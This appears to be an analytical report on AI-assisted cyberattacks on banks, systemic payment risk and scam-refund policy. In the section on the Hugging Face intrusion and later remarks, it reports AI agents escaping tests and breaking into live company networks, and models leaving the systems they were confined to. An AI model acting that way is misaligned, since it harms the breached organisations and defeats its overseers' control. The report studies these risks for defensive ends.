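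The main tool was ARTEX, a free AI agent for penetration testing. A Chinese security engineer published it this year with a notice against using it on live systems, according to AsiaOne's *CrowdStrike says China-based suspect used AI tools in South Korean bank hacks* (2026). ARTEX has no language model of its own, so the user has to connect one.

This attacker mostly used DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, but also used Grok 4.6 and GLM-5.3, a model made by the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Grok and GLM ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Claude Code can run other companies' models (Wang and colleagues used it with an earlier version of GLM), so its use here does not show that a Claude model did the hacking. However, the attacker reportedly asked Claude where people sell stolen Korean data.

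CrowdStrike concluded with "moderate confidence" that the attacker was probably a Chinese speaker who wanted money. Its evidence was the use of ARTEX and prompts written in Chinese. The prompts are the better evidence, because anyone can download ARTEX. In one session the attacker asked for a CV for a 26-year-old security researcher in Guangdong province. CrowdStrike thought the details probably belonged to the attacker, but they could be false. A man who answered when a reporter called the phone number in the report said he knew nothing about the matter.

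Much else is unconfirmed, including how much data the attacker took. *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026) reports that on 8 October police did not know whether they were looking for one person or a group. CrowdStrike linked its suspect to "multiple" institutions but not to all 16, and the Commission described the attacks only as the suspected work of AI agents. Some of the 16 may therefore have had a different attacker, or one who made little use of AI.

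Police may never learn who attacked a bank. Korean financial firms have reported 18 suspected hacks from overseas since 2024, and nobody has identified the attacker in 16 of them, according to The Korea Times' *Attackers unidentified in most hacking attacks on financial firms* (2026).

In November the Financial Security Institute, the state-run body that assesses the security of Korean banks and insurers, discovered that it had been hacked too. The hackers had reached the website it uses for those assessments and may have taken information that firms had submitted about their defences, according to The Korea Times' *Financial Security Institute reports data leak following hacking attack* (2026). It is unclear whether the hackers used AI or were connected to the October breaches. But a list of firms with weak security would help the next attacker find targets faster, with or without AI. Katie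 Moussouris had given a similar warning about Gold Eagle.

### Whether AI or weak security was to blame

Adam Meyers, who oversees the CrowdStrike team that investigated the attacks, puts much of the blame on the banks. He told Moon (2026), in *AI gave the hacker the tools, weak security opened the door*, that "there was no security and poor hygiene on those systems". The attacker used well-known techniques against websites. Meyers suggested that firms which tested their central banking systems but not their staff and partner systems had left the latter exposed.

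The regulators' checks support this, and unlike CrowdStrike, regulators have no commercial interest in telling banks to improve their security. By 8 October, the regulators had reviewed 555 financial firms and found security deficiencies at 130 (23%), according to Park.

However, Meyers described the attacker as inexperienced and, when asked which parts of the attack AI had made possible, answered "All of it." The weaknesses had presumably been there for some time, and skilled criminals could have used them, but an unskilled person without AI could not have exploited them at several institutions within a couple of weeks.

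Both causes were probably necessary. A bank cannot change what criminals download, so the neglected staff system matters more to it. A supervisor estimating how many banks will be breached next year also has to consider how many more people can now find and use such a system.

The British evidence is similar. Martin (2026) wrote in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that in late September nobody had yet seen attacks rise to match the record number of patches. In *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, Martin (2026) reported that by 24 November the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI, with ARTEX the most common tool. The NCSC said none of the weaknesses involved were new.

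One week later, after the Zero Energy result, the same agency described a "major step change". The two statements are compatible, because the first was about tools criminals were already using and the second was about models most criminals could not yet use freely. But the Zero Energy result limits the argument about weak security. Basic protections would probably have stopped the Korean attacker, whereas two models got into Zero Energy despite such protections, although no one was there to stop them.

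### The Hugging Face intrusion

The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face by the OpenAI agent that escaped from a test is the best evidence that a strong model can defeat a real company's security. The agent found previously unknown flaws by itself and entered the company's live network, according to *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) by Booz Allen, a consultancy that does cyber security work. Booz Allen counts this as a complete attack carried out by AI alone. OpenAI says that Astra, the model that later beat Zero Energy, was not involved.

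AI models from Google, Anthropic and Meta also reached real systems during security tests that summer. Martin reported in September that the models used simple methods in most of the summer's cases, such as reusing exposed passwords. Australia has also said that an OpenAI agent breached a government health statistics website in June, according to AsiaOne.

These incidents show that models can succeed outside simulations, but the conditions at Hugging Face were unusual. The agent started inside a developer's test, where models often run with fewer safeguards and more computing power than a criminal could easily get. Nobody had chosen Hugging Face as a difficult target. The company also lets outsiders upload models and data, which gives an intruder more opportunities than a typical bank's website does.

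The incident also does not show how often such attacks succeed. People learned of it because the attack worked, and nobody has published how many times models under test have tried and failed to enter real systems.

### How a bank differs from a test network

A bank has staff who look for intruders, and it usually divides its network into separate sections. How much these defenses help depends on how many steps the attacker needs to take.

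Suppose each step carries a fixed chance that the attacker sets off an alarm and staff stop the attack. The table shows the attacker's chance of finishing. The figures are invented, except for the 32 steps of The Last Ones.

| Chance of being stopped at each step | Attack with 3 steps | Attack with 32 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 94% | 52% |
| 5% | 86% | 19% |
| 10% | 73% | 3% |

Monitoring that rarely stops an attack with few steps can stop almost all attacks with many. Taking records from a badly protected website may need only a few steps, while taking over a whole bank needs many. This may partly explain why the Korean attacker got customer data and nothing worse has been reported.

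Even the 3% chance of success in the bottom row leaves some risk, because an attacker can try other banks. Against 30 separate banks with the same defences, the chance of completing at least one long attack would be about 65%.

The table also assumes that each alarm gives staff an independent chance to react. In practice, teams may range from catching nearly every intruder to missing them all. *Water sector passes, government sector fails* (Starks, 2026) describes two exercises, reported in August by the American cyber security agency CISA, in which the agency's own staff broke into real organisations. A water facility quickly isolated them, but a government organisation did not act on its security alerts. The exercises show why it matters that AISI's networks had no defenders, because a bank that does not respond to its alarms has much the same protection as Zero Energy did. However, the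 attackers in these exercises were people, and neither target was a bank.

Speed adds to the difficulty. The fastest Zero Energy run would have given a security team a little over five hours to notice and respond. That is plenty of time if the team is on duty all night, but far too little if nobody checks alerts over the weekend.

In other respects a real bank is an easier target than Zero Energy. AISI's designers built one network and reviewed it as a whole. Many banks have added new systems to old ones over decades, and some of the old ones are hard to patch. Banks also give access to suppliers and partners, like the loan brokers whose inquiry service the Korean attacker entered. Reviewing all of this as carefully as AISI reviewed its network would be a huge job, and an attacker needs to find only one weakness that the bank missed.

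The tests also exclude human help, because AISI wanted to know what the models could do alone. But a criminal can take over when the model gets stuck, or phone an employee and ask for a password. A model that completes 22 of 32 steps fails the test, but it could still save a skilled hacker most of the work.

Banks can also use AI in defence, but this can conflict with older protections. South Korea's rules require financial firms to separate their internal networks from the internet, which makes it harder for intruders to get in but also harder for banks to use AI models that run online. Lee reported on 8 October that, after the breaches, the authorities were considering whether to relax the rules so that banks could strengthen their AI defences. This might benefit a bank with an able security team, but it could make a bank that had forgotten to test its staff systems more vulnerable to intruders.

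### Stealing data, stopping a service and moving money

An attacker who can steal a bank's data cannot necessarily stop its services or take its money, and the evidence on whether AI attacks can do each of these is very different. Criminals already use AI to help trick customers or employees into paying, but the table leaves out this kind of fraud.

| Harm | Evidence from tests | Evidence from attacks on financial firms |
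|---|---|---|
| Stealing data | Models reached protected information in ExploitGym | Shown in South Korea |
| Stopping a service | Indirect: models took control of whole simulated networks | Not shown for AI-assisted attackers |
| Moving money | None, as the tests did not include a payment system | Not shown for AI-assisted attackers |

Stolen data can do lasting harm. A resident registration number is harder to change after a breach than a password, and a scam caller who knows it will sound more convincing when posing as the bank. The attacker's questions about where to sell Korean data suggest a plan to profit without accessing any accounts.

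Ransomware disrupted Seoul Guarantee Insurance's services for 64 hours, according to The Korea Times, though there is no sign that AI played a part. An AI model that controls a company's whole network could probably do similar damage, since shutting systems down is usually easier than capturing them. The lack of a confirmed case is therefore little reassurance for banks. The tests do not show whether a model could reach a payment service that a bank keeps separate from its office network, or whether it could do so before anyone noticed.

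Moving money is harder, because it takes more than control of the network. The thief has to send payment orders that look normal enough to pass checks at that bank and at others, and then needs accounts from which to withdraw the money before someone freezes it. The hackers in the Bangladesh Bank case controlled the right computers but still failed to get about nine-tenths of what they tried to take. AI could help with some of this, for example by studying a bank's past payments and imitating them, but neither AISI's networks nor ExploitGym tested that.

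Better tests are possible. In April AISI said it planned to use networks with active monitoring and people responding to attacks as they happen. Financial supervisors could go further, since the EU's threat-led penetration tests already target banks' live systems. Testers could use a model as strong as GPT-6.2 Astra to see whether the bank's own staff catch it, and could have it try to send a harmless payment. They would need strict limits on what the model could reach, because several models have left the systems they were supposed to stay in.

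## Whether a breach at one bank or supplier could spread

An attack that shuts down a bank for a day endangers the wider financial system only if its effects reach firms that weren't attacked. This could happen in four main ways.

Banks use the payments they receive to fund the payments they send, so a bank that stops sending can leave others short of cash. A shared operator, such as a payment system, or a shared supplier, such as a cloud company, could also fail. Customers who hear about an attack may withdraw their money, perhaps even from safe banks.

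Economists call a wave of such withdrawals a cyber run. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) describes it as a loss of confidence that spreads like an ordinary bank run after an attack has stopped a bank's systems or corrupted its data. In an ordinary run, people hurry to withdraw because those who wait may not get their money. Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee (2020), in *Cyber Risk and the U.S. Financial System*, point out that customers may have less reason to hurry when a bank's systems are down, because nobody can withdraw. But they warn that worried customers may instead withdraw money from the parts of the bank that still work, or from other banks they distrust.

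### How one silent bank leaves two others short

Suppose banks A, B and C each start the day with $30 million in their accounts at the central bank. A owes B and C $40 million each, and they each owe A the same amount. B and C owe each other $20 million. On a normal day these payments cancel out.

Now an attack leaves A unable to send payments. Money still arrives in A's account, because the central bank moves it as soon as the sender gives the order, without any action by A. The table shows each bank's balance at the end of the day, in millions of dollars. A negative balance is the amount the bank would have to borrow to make all its payments.

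| | Bank A | Bank B | Bank C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal day | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| A cannot send | 110 | −10 | −10 |
| A cannot send, and B holds back its payment to C | 110 | 10 | −30 |
| A cannot send, and B and C stop paying A | 30 | 30 | 30 |

B and C run short of money although nobody attacked them. The money still exists, but it is stuck in A's account, and A cannot lend it to them.

B can protect itself by withholding what it owes C, which economists call liquidity hoarding, but this triples C's shortage. If B and C learn of the attack early enough and both stop paying A, neither runs short, but $160 million of payments to and from A still do not happen that day.

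### The New York Fed's simulation

Eisenbach and colleagues, then economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, ran a similar exercise with real payments made in 2018 through Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's system for large payments. Fedwire carried about $2.8 trillion on an average day that year, and the five most active banks sent nearly half of it. For each day, they removed all the payments sent by one of those five banks, left the other banks' payments unchanged, and recalculated how much money the other banks would have had that evening.

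A bank counted as impaired if its balance fell more than two standard deviations below its average for the previous 30 days. On average, an attack impaired only 6% of banks, but these held about 38% of bank assets, excluding those of the attacked bank. The published version, *Cyber risk and the US financial system* (2022), lowered the 38% estimate to 31%. The share is high mainly because the biggest banks make such large payments to each other.

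An impaired bank may still have plenty of money, so this does not mean that a third of the banking system would fail. If a bank usually holds $10 billion and the standard deviation is $1 billion, it counts as impaired at $7.9 billion. The researchers chose this threshold because they could not see how much cash each bank needed.

Some of the simulation's other assumptions also make the result worse than a real attack might be. The attacked bank sends no payments all day, other banks keep paying it, and the central bank does not step in. But the simulation is too mild in assuming that no customers or lenders withdraw their money.

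When the researchers let banks hoard, the share of the system impaired hardly changed, but banks could fail to make payments worth more than 2.5 times a day's US economic output. That is still less than a tenth of what Fedwire normally carries, which is roughly 30 times a day's output, and most of the missing payments are the attacked bank's own.

A longer attack does far more damage. After one day, it would take an average of $122 billion to bring the impaired banks back up to the threshold, and after five days it would take $1 trillion. By then, 37% of banks would have run out of reserves altogether. This result depends heavily on the assumption that other banks would keep paying the attacked bank for five days while it sends nothing back, when they would surely stop by the second morning.

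Unlike an accident, an attack can be timed to do more damage. The damage was about 11% greater than average on days when payments are usually heavy, and 63% greater on the worst day for each target. To pick the worst day, an attacker would need detailed knowledge of many banks' payments, but an intruder who had spent months inside one bank could at least learn when that bank pays out the most. *When It Rains, It Pours* (Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee, 2022), a later paper by the same economists, found that an attack could do more harm when financial markets were already under stress.

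### Shared operators and suppliers

A shared operator can be hard to replace even when banks have another way to pay. CHIPS, a private American payment system, and CLS, which settles currency trades, each handled about $1.7 trillion a day in 2018. Both reduce the cash banks need by offsetting payments that go in opposite directions. If CHIPS failed, its members could send the same payments through Fedwire, but they would have to send each one in full. Eisenbach and colleagues estimated that these extra payments would average three times the banks' reserve balances. For CLS, they estimated twice the balances. Banks can reuse money as it comes in, so they would not need the full amount at once, but they could easily run short if everyone waited for others to pay first.

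The researchers also used confidential client lists to simulate an attack on a shared supplier, a data company that served several large and medium-sized banks. The simulated attack impaired banks with 60% of all assets. This figure includes the supplier's own clients, so it is not directly comparable with the 38% for an attack on a single bank.

Newer work by Federal Reserve economists also suggests that suppliers are a source of risk. *Cyber Vulnerabilities at Large US Financial Institutions and Their Third-Party Service Providers* (Chang, Dice and colleagues, 2025) uses a commercial company's security scores to compare the 100 largest American banks with about 200 suppliers that many financial firms share. It classes 55% of the suppliers as high-risk, against 27% of the banks. The scores rely mostly on what outsiders can see, and part of the score rises with a firm's size, so a very large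 supplier may look risky even if its defences are good.

They also ran 50,000 simulations of several kinds of disaster. In one kind, destructive software hits a cloud company and affects up to 90 of the 100 banks. The median loss was only $0.2 billion, but in the worst one in a thousand simulations the banks lost at least $43.5 billion, mostly because business stopped. That is about 5% of their combined yearly revenue, which they could probably survive if the losses were divided evenly among them. However, the simulations leave out how losses could spread from one firm to another, so they cannot show whether such a disaster would become a crisis.

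*Systemic Cyber Risk* (Baker and Lee, 2026) presents an index of the American financial system's exposure to cyber risk, using data on roughly 5,000 financial firms and suppliers. Most of the risk came from a few of the largest financial firms. Among suppliers, Microsoft, Google, Cisco and Apple contributed the most, which suggests that a single flaw in one of their products could reach the most banks. These were also broadly the companies with the most known software flaws over the past five years. That does not show that their products are less secure, because large companies sell more software and attract more people looking for flaws.

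### An attack on a supplier to many banks

The best evidence on how far an attack spreads comes from a real multi-day attack on a technology company serving American banks. Kotidis and Schreft (2023) studied it using confidential records in *The Propagation of Cyberattacks through the Financial System*. They withheld the company's name, the dates and the method of attack to protect the company.

When the company discovered the attack, it took its systems offline. Clients that normally sent their Fedwire payments through it had to use slower manual methods. On the first day, they sent 46% less by value than banks that did not depend on the company. Staff needed prior authorisation for the manual methods and had to prove who they were, so each day started slowly.

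The trouble then spread much as in the three-bank example. Banks that had no connection with the company received less money than usual from those that did. Small banks, especially those with little cash, borrowed from the Federal Reserve. Larger ones borrowed from other banks, and the very largest used their own reserves.

The attack went no further, partly because the Federal Reserve kept Fedwire open late. Banks that had been short of money during the day used the extra hours to send their own payments. Otherwise, they might have passed the shortage on to a third group of banks.

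On the worst day, the attack disrupted only 0.32% of all Fedwire payments. The manual methods more than halved the disruption, which would otherwise have reached 0.7%. Even that would have been small, because the company's clients, though fairly large on average, sent only a small share of Fedwire payments. Most payments come from a few giant banks that usually connect directly. The backup arrangements worked for this supplier, but they might not have been enough if one of those banks had stopped sending payments.

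### ICBC, CrowdStrike and the outages of November 2026

In November 2023, ransomware hit the American unit of ICBC, a Chinese state-owned bank. Chang and colleagues report that it disrupted ICBC's handling of trades in US government bonds and of short-term loans backed by them, and briefly affected the whole market for those bonds. The unit reportedly owed another bank about $9 billion for a time, and its parent supplied the money. A smaller firm without a rich parent might have failed, leaving its trading partners with losses as well as delays.

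The faulty CrowdStrike update of July 2024 reached far more organisations at once. It crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including some at banks, and staff had to restart many of them by hand. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, which protected computers that had not yet received it, and soon explained how to repair those that had crashed. The fault did not corrupt banks' records, and because it struck on a Friday, banks had the weekend to catch up. An attacker who spread a malicious update the same way would not have published a repair and might have destroyed the data.

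The outages of November 2026 looked more like the start of a crisis because they hit Microsoft's email and office services, American air traffic control, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency within about a week. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the US government said there was "zero" sign that the outages were linked or that attackers had caused them. The article adds that the race to patch flaws found by AI can cause faults, though this does not show that it caused these outages.

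On Monday 16 November, JPMorgan Chase customers reported problems withdrawing money and using their accounts for hours before the systems recovered that evening, according to Mack, Casiano and Curto (2026), in *JPMorgan Chase systems recovering following hourslong nationwide technical outage*. The bank blamed a software bug in equipment on its own premises. Customers of other banks complained too, but Bussewitz and Sweet (2026), in *A technical issue at JPMorgan Chase triggers online banking delays*, report that the delays seemed to affect only their dealings with Chase. Zelle, a payment network that many American banks share, was fully operational.

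That week the bank also disclosed that hackers had accessed some customers' marketing data, but said this was unrelated to the outage (Boggs, 2026, *Chase Bank customers may be affected after hackers access marketing data*).

Although JPMorgan is the largest American bank, its outage does not appear to match the New York Fed's simulation, which assumes that a bank stops sending large payments to other banks. The reports describe trouble with customers' accounts and small transfers but do not mention a halt in large payments. The outage also ended the same day, and the bank quickly named a cause that gave customers of other banks no reason to worry. The outage shows that a big bank can fail its customers for several hours without starting a run, but it is little evidence of what would happen if an outage lasted a week.

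### Whether central banks could contain the damage

Sceptics can point out that none of these events became a financial crisis, and that the authorities have strong tools for stopping one. A central bank can lend to banks that are short of cash, operators can keep payment systems open late, and banks can send their most important payments by hand.

Theory also supports this view. According to research cited in *Cyber-Financial Contagion* (2026), which models an attack on an AI supplier to banks, losses passed directly from one firm to another rarely explain past crises. Something has to amplify them, such as a run or a fire sale, in which firms that need cash sell so many assets at once that prices collapse. A central bank can remove the need for both by lending quickly.

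American banks also hold far more reserves to absorb missing payments than they once did. Around the time of the 11 September 2001 attacks, they used each dollar of reserves about 125 times a day, according to Money and Banking's *Cyber risk financial stability and the payments system*. When some banks had to close, money sent to them got stuck, and the Federal Reserve had to add much more. In 2018, banks held about $2 trillion in reserves and sent $2.8 trillion a day, so they used each dollar only once or twice.

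The Federal Reserve could cover even the $1 trillion shortfall in the five-day simulation, since it added about $3 trillion to its balance sheet in three months in 2020. Getting the money to the right banks within hours would be harder, because some of them might be unable to send a request or prove who they were.

Loans are much less useful if attackers have corrupted a bank's records, because lending does not restore the record of what each customer owns. Eisenbach and colleagues suggest that the authorities might then have to declare a bank holiday, a temporary closure that gives staff time to rebuild the records. A closure of a day or two would probably be tolerable, but one lasting several weeks would leave people unable to pay their rent and could frighten customers of other banks into withdrawing cash.

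Central banks also do not lend freely to everyone. Chang and colleagues cite the economists Darrell Duffie and Josh Younger, who thought emergency loans might well prevent a run on the banks themselves. But investment funds and companies could still refuse to send money through a bank they distrusted. Payments would then slow across the economy even if every bank had enough cash.

The sceptics are probably right about an attack that hits one bank or supplier, lasts a few days and leaves the records intact. All the real cases so far have been roughly like this. The Teller Window, a New York Fed publication, reports that speakers at the bank's 2026 cyber conference warned against taking too much comfort from this record, since a large loss may not have happened yet.

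### What several attacks at once would change

Most backup plans rely on help from a firm that is still working normally, and such firms are harder to find when several are in trouble. In the three-bank example, if attackers cut off both A and B, C has to find $30 million instead of $10 million. In the real attack on the supplier, larger banks borrowed from other banks, but borrowing works only while enough banks have money to spare and trust each other to repay it.

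The number of available staff also limits manual methods. In a hypothetical example, a central bank's staff can check identities and set up manual payments for 20 banks a day. If one supplier with 20 client banks fails, all of them can send payments by the end of the first day. If three such suppliers fail together, the last 20 banks have to wait until the third day, and the shortages they cause grow in the meantime. The central bank could hire more staff for such an event, but it would have to train them well in advance.

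Each bank can also overestimate how much help will be available. Eisenbach and colleagues compare this with investors who all expect to sell the same asset in a crisis and forget that the others will be selling too. A bank's backup supplier, for example, may have promised the same spare computers to fifty other banks.

Uncertainty would also be greater if several banks stopped at once. When one bank has a known fault, the others can keep trading among themselves, but if three stop within an hour, nobody knows which will be next, and holding back payments starts to look sensible to every bank. The authorities could reassure banks by announcing which ones were safe, but they would have to be sure, and checking a large bank's systems for intruders takes time.

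Attackers might not need to hit large banks. In another test, Eisenbach and colleagues looked for groups of small institutions, including branches of foreign banks, that would impair one of the five most active banks if they stopped sending payments. They found such a group on 180 of the 250 working days in 2018, and on half of those days one or two institutions were enough. They chose these institutions with full knowledge of each day's payments, which an attacker would not have, and on some days the big bank was already close to the threshold for impairment. Still, the result is a good reason to worry about foreign branches, which often send far larger payments than their size suggests.

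AI matters here mainly because it could let one group attack many firms in the same week, as Adrian and colleagues fear. No attackers are publicly known to have stopped payments at several large banks at once, with or without AI. The South Korean attacker reached several institutions within a couple of weeks, but stole data and left payments running.

### AI models that react alike

Banks and investors could also get into trouble at the same time without an attack, if they rely on AI models that react to bad news in the same way. Danielsson and Uthemann (2025) studied this danger in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises* using game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what others decide.

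Suppose ten funds each own $1 billion of the same bond, and every $1 billion sold lowers its price by 2%. If the funds interpret bad news differently and only two sell, the price falls by about 4%. If all ten use similar models and sell, it falls by about 20%. An investor who had borrowed $90 of every $100 spent on the bond would lose everything if the price fell by 10%, and any further fall would leave them unable to repay their banks in full.

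This can happen even if no fund makes a mistake. A fund that expects the others to sell will want to sell first, while the price is still high. Economists call this a strategic complementarity: an action becomes more attractive as more people take it. Fast models trained on the same data may all start selling within seconds, whereas human traders might have taken days, giving buyers time to appear. Danielsson and Uthemann therefore expect AI to make crises faster and more severe, particularly where firms already have large debts or too little cash.

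They think AI could also calm markets, depending on how bad the shock is and what goals firms give their models. If two of the ten funds had set their models to look for bargains, those funds might start buying after the first 4% fall.

The argument comes from a theoretical model, not from the record of a crisis that AI caused. Two firms that rent the same AI model may still act differently, because they own different assets, give it different instructions and have different rules about when to sell. People copied each other in panics long before AI, so the important question is whether AI models are more alike than the traders they replace. Supervisors could test this by giving many firms' systems the same imaginary bad news and comparing their responses.

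If the danger is real, the usual remedies may be too slow or too blunt. Stock exchanges can suspend trading when prices fall too fast, but Danielsson (2025) argues in *AI and financial stability* that switching off an AI system could cause more disruption than leaving it on.

*Artificial intelligence and financial crises* proposes that the authorities build AI systems, connect them directly to those of private firms, and set up emergency lending that starts automatically. Automatic loans would arrive in time to stop a sale that takes minutes. But firms that could count on them might take bigger risks, and a hacker who falsified a bank's figures might trigger an unnecessary loan. The central bank would probably still want a person to approve the largest loans, even though this would slow those loans down.

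## Whether payment controls can contain AI-enabled fraud

Most criminals who attack banks or their customers want money they can spend. However convincing AI makes the deception, they still have to move the money into an account they control and then out of the banking system. Banks can intervene at either step, often without knowing whether the criminal used AI.

### From opening an account to freezing it

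A criminal who poses as a builder to divert a customer's £4,000 payment first needs an account to receive it. According to a summary by Consumer Finance Monitor (2024), FinCEN's deepfake alert (2024) described criminals who used AI to open accounts and then moved stolen money through them.

FinCEN's warning signs include a customer photo that matches one in an online gallery of AI-made faces, and a webcam plug-in running during a live video check. A criminal can avoid a gallery match by generating a new face for each account. The plug-in is harder to avoid, because the criminal needs some way to feed the fake video into the banking app. A later FinCEN notice, in August 2025, covered the kiosks where scam victims turn cash into cryptocurrency, which are another part of these crimes.

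When a customer enters a payment, the bank can compare the payee's name with the name on the receiving account. British banks covering about 90% of transfers introduced this check from 2020, according to Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026). Euro area banks have had to do it since October 2025, according to The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026). The check should catch a criminal posing as the customer's builder, unless the criminal says that payments go through an accountant. It helps less when someone buys from a stranger, because the buyer does not know what name to expect. Britain's losses from authorised push payment fraud peaked in 2021, when the check already covered most transfers.

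The bank's software also scores the payment for signs of fraud, and the bank can respond to a high score with a warning, a delay or a refusal. A victim coached by the scammer may insist that the payment is genuine, so some banks have specialist staff who telephone the customer, a practice they call "breaking the spell". Since October 2024, British law has let banks hold a suspicious payment until the end of the fourth business day after the order. Singapore went further in July 2025 and let the police order banks to restrict the account of a person who refuses to believe they are being scammed.

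If the payment goes through, the receiving bank can best see what happens next. An account that receives £4,000 and sends £3,950 elsewhere ten minutes later probably belongs to a money mule. The next account may belong to another mule, so banks have to trace the money through several accounts. British firms told Frontier Economics about fewer measures against this onward movement than against the original payment.

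Banks report suspicious activity to the authorities, and in the United States they must add the tag "FIN-2024-DEEPFAKEFRAUD" when they suspect a deepfake (Kennedy, 2024). The tag helps investigators connect and count cases, but only a freeze stops the money from moving, and it usually comes too late. In the first year of Britain's refund scheme, banks recovered just 16% of the value of qualifying claims.

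### Who pays for a scam

Banks have more reason to use these controls if they have to pay when the controls fail. Suppose software costing £1 million a year would keep £3 million of scam payments out of a receiving bank's accounts. If the bank pays nothing towards refunds, buying the software leaves it £1 million worse off. If it has to pay half, the software saves it £1.5 million in refunds, leaving it £500,000 better off.

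Since 7 October 2024, a fraud victim's bank in Britain has normally had to refund an eligible payment within five business days, up to £85,000 per claim, and the receiving bank pays half of the refund. The victim's bank may deduct up to £100 and may refuse a customer who took too little care, but neither exception applies to customers whose vulnerability affected their ability to protect themselves. A customer tricked out of £200,000 could still lose £115,000, but more than 99% of eligible claims are below the cap.

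Other countries divide the losses differently.

| Place | Status in December 2026 | Main losses covered | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | In force since October 2024 | Domestic transfers that a consumer was tricked into making | The sending and receiving banks, half each |
| Singapore | In force since December 2024 | Payments a thief makes after stealing login details through a fake website | The bank or phone company, if it failed in a set duty |
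| Australia | Law passed in February 2025, with duties that start industry by industry | Scams in general | A regulated business that failed in its duties |
| EU | Final vote due on 14 December 2026 | Payments to a fraudster posing as the victim's own bank | The victim's bank |
| South Korea | Planned | Voice phishing | Financial firms, even without fault |

In Singapore, a bank pays the whole loss if it missed one of its duties, such as a 12-hour block on risky actions after someone sets up a new security token. If the bank met its duties but the phone company did not, the phone company pays. If both complied, the customer bears the loss. A bank that has met every duty has little financial reason to do more. A British bank may have to pay even if its controls were good, so it has a financial reason to keep improving them.

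Australia's law can also cover social media and other online platforms, where many scams begin. It allows heavy fines but does not give victims an automatic refund. Those seeking compensation may have to rely on evidence held by the companies they are complaining about.

The EU's Payment Services Regulation is nearly finished. The Council, which represents the member states, adopted its position by 27 votes to none on 29 October (Berryman, *Two EU sites, two clocks*, 2026). A parliamentary committee approved the text on 1 December (Jornal Económico, *Comissão do PE aprova reembolso da banca por burlas*, 2026). If the regulation takes effect in January 2027, most of it will apply from October 2028 and its wider name check from April 2029.

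Under the agreement announced in the European Parliament's *Payment services deal*, a bank would have to refund a customer tricked by a cloned voice claiming to call from that bank, but not by one imitating a grandchild. The victim would also have to report the fraud to the police, and the bank could refuse the refund if it had good reason to suspect gross negligence. An online platform that knew about fraudulent content and left it up would have to compensate banks for the refunds.

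The South Korean government plans to make financial firms liable even when they are not at fault, and wants guidelines for freezing accounts immediately in response to new types of phishing (Kim, 2026, *FSC chief urges top financial groups to brace for AI-era hacking*). American law generally makes banks refund unauthorised transfers but not payments that customers were tricked into sending. In June a House committee advanced bills to give banks more freedom to fight payment fraud (PYMNTS, 2026, *Banks Gain New Fraud Tools as House Panel Advances Payments Bills*).

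### What happened after Britain made banks pay

Frontier Economics evaluated the British scheme for the Payment Systems Regulator, which had created the scheme. The evaluation compared the scheme's first year with April to December 2023. After adjusting for seasonal variation, the value of scam payments sent through Faster Payments was 21% lower in the scheme's first year, a fall of about £73 million a year.

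| | Before the scheme | After it began |
|---|---|---|
| Scam payments a month | 39,600 | 34,700 |
| Scam losses per £1 million sent | £181 | £116 |
| Share of losses refunded | 54% | 65% |
| Yearly losses from scam payments abroad | £21 million (2023) | £60 million (2025) |
| Yearly losses from scam payments to cryptocurrency exchanges | £59 million (2023) | £153 million (2025) |

UK Finance recorded a 19% rise for 2025, which contradicts this less than it seems to. Its figure includes older scams, while Frontier dates each scam by when the victim paid. When Frontier instead sorted its data by claim date and left out investment scams, the two sets of figures broadly agreed.

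The evaluation's main weakness is its coverage of investment scams. To compare the two periods fairly, Frontier measured only losses that victims reported within six months. Evidence from Refundee, a company that represents victims, suggests that victims may take 18 months on average to report investment scams. Frontier therefore cannot tell whether the scheme reduced them. If criminals moved from quick scams to slow ones, the measured losses would fall even if total losses did not. AI may well encourage this shift, because it makes long conversations with victims cheaper.

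The delay also matters for refunds, because victims normally have to claim within 13 months. Many people who lose money to an investment scam could discover the fraud too late to claim.

The Payment Systems Regulator's summary attributed the fall in losses to the policy, while its evaluator, Frontier, concluded only that the policy had contributed. Every bank came under the rules at the same time, so there was no unaffected group for comparison. More banks also adopted the name check during the period, and some firms may have been improving weak controls anyway.

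Frontier's best evidence is that the firms with the most fraud improved most. The five firms that had received the most scam money, relative to their total payments, reduced that rate by between 52% and 94%. The five with the lowest rates reduced theirs by at most 23%. Chance may explain part of this, since firms often do better after an unusually bad year. But the worst firms' rates had been 25 to 40 times the best firms' rates, too large a gap to dismiss as bad luck. Several firms also said the threat of paying refunds had led them to invest.

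Some fraud probably moved elsewhere. If the scheme caused the whole £39 million rise in scam payments abroad, more than half of the £73 million improvement came from payments moving abroad. The rise in payments to cryptocurrency exchanges is harder to interpret, because it began before the scheme and Frontier's total already includes many of those payments. Britain's weaker banks had some of the largest falls, so the results do not suggest that scammers simply moved to them.

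The scheme also cost firms an estimated £44–56 million a year, mostly for preventing fraud. Subtracting that from £73 million leaves a net benefit of £17–29 million. When Frontier also added £18 million for scams that victims had not yet reported and subtracted the £39 million lost abroad, the result ranged from a £4 million loss to an £8 million gain. Frontier still thinks the scheme was worthwhile, because fraud would probably have grown without it, partly because of AI. That is plausible, but nobody knows how much fraud would have grown.

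Customers got more of their money back, but official figures can make the scheme look more generous than it is. The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) reports that banks refunded 88% of losses in the first 18 months. Frontier explains that this kind of figure leaves out claims that firms consider ineligible. About 137,000 of the 438,300 claims in that period, or 31%, were outside the scheme. The 65% in the table includes losses from such claims, so it is a better guide to what victims as a whole can expect.

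### Banks' evidence on fraud detection

UK Finance estimates that the banking industry prevented £1.68 billion of fraud in 2025, or 70p in every £1 attempted (Payment Expert, 2026). The 70p figure matches the data if losses include only the £703 million of unauthorised fraud, such as payments with stolen cards. With the full £1.28 billion of losses included, the share prevented would be only 57%. The 70p figure is therefore weak evidence of how well banks stop customers from sending money to scammers.

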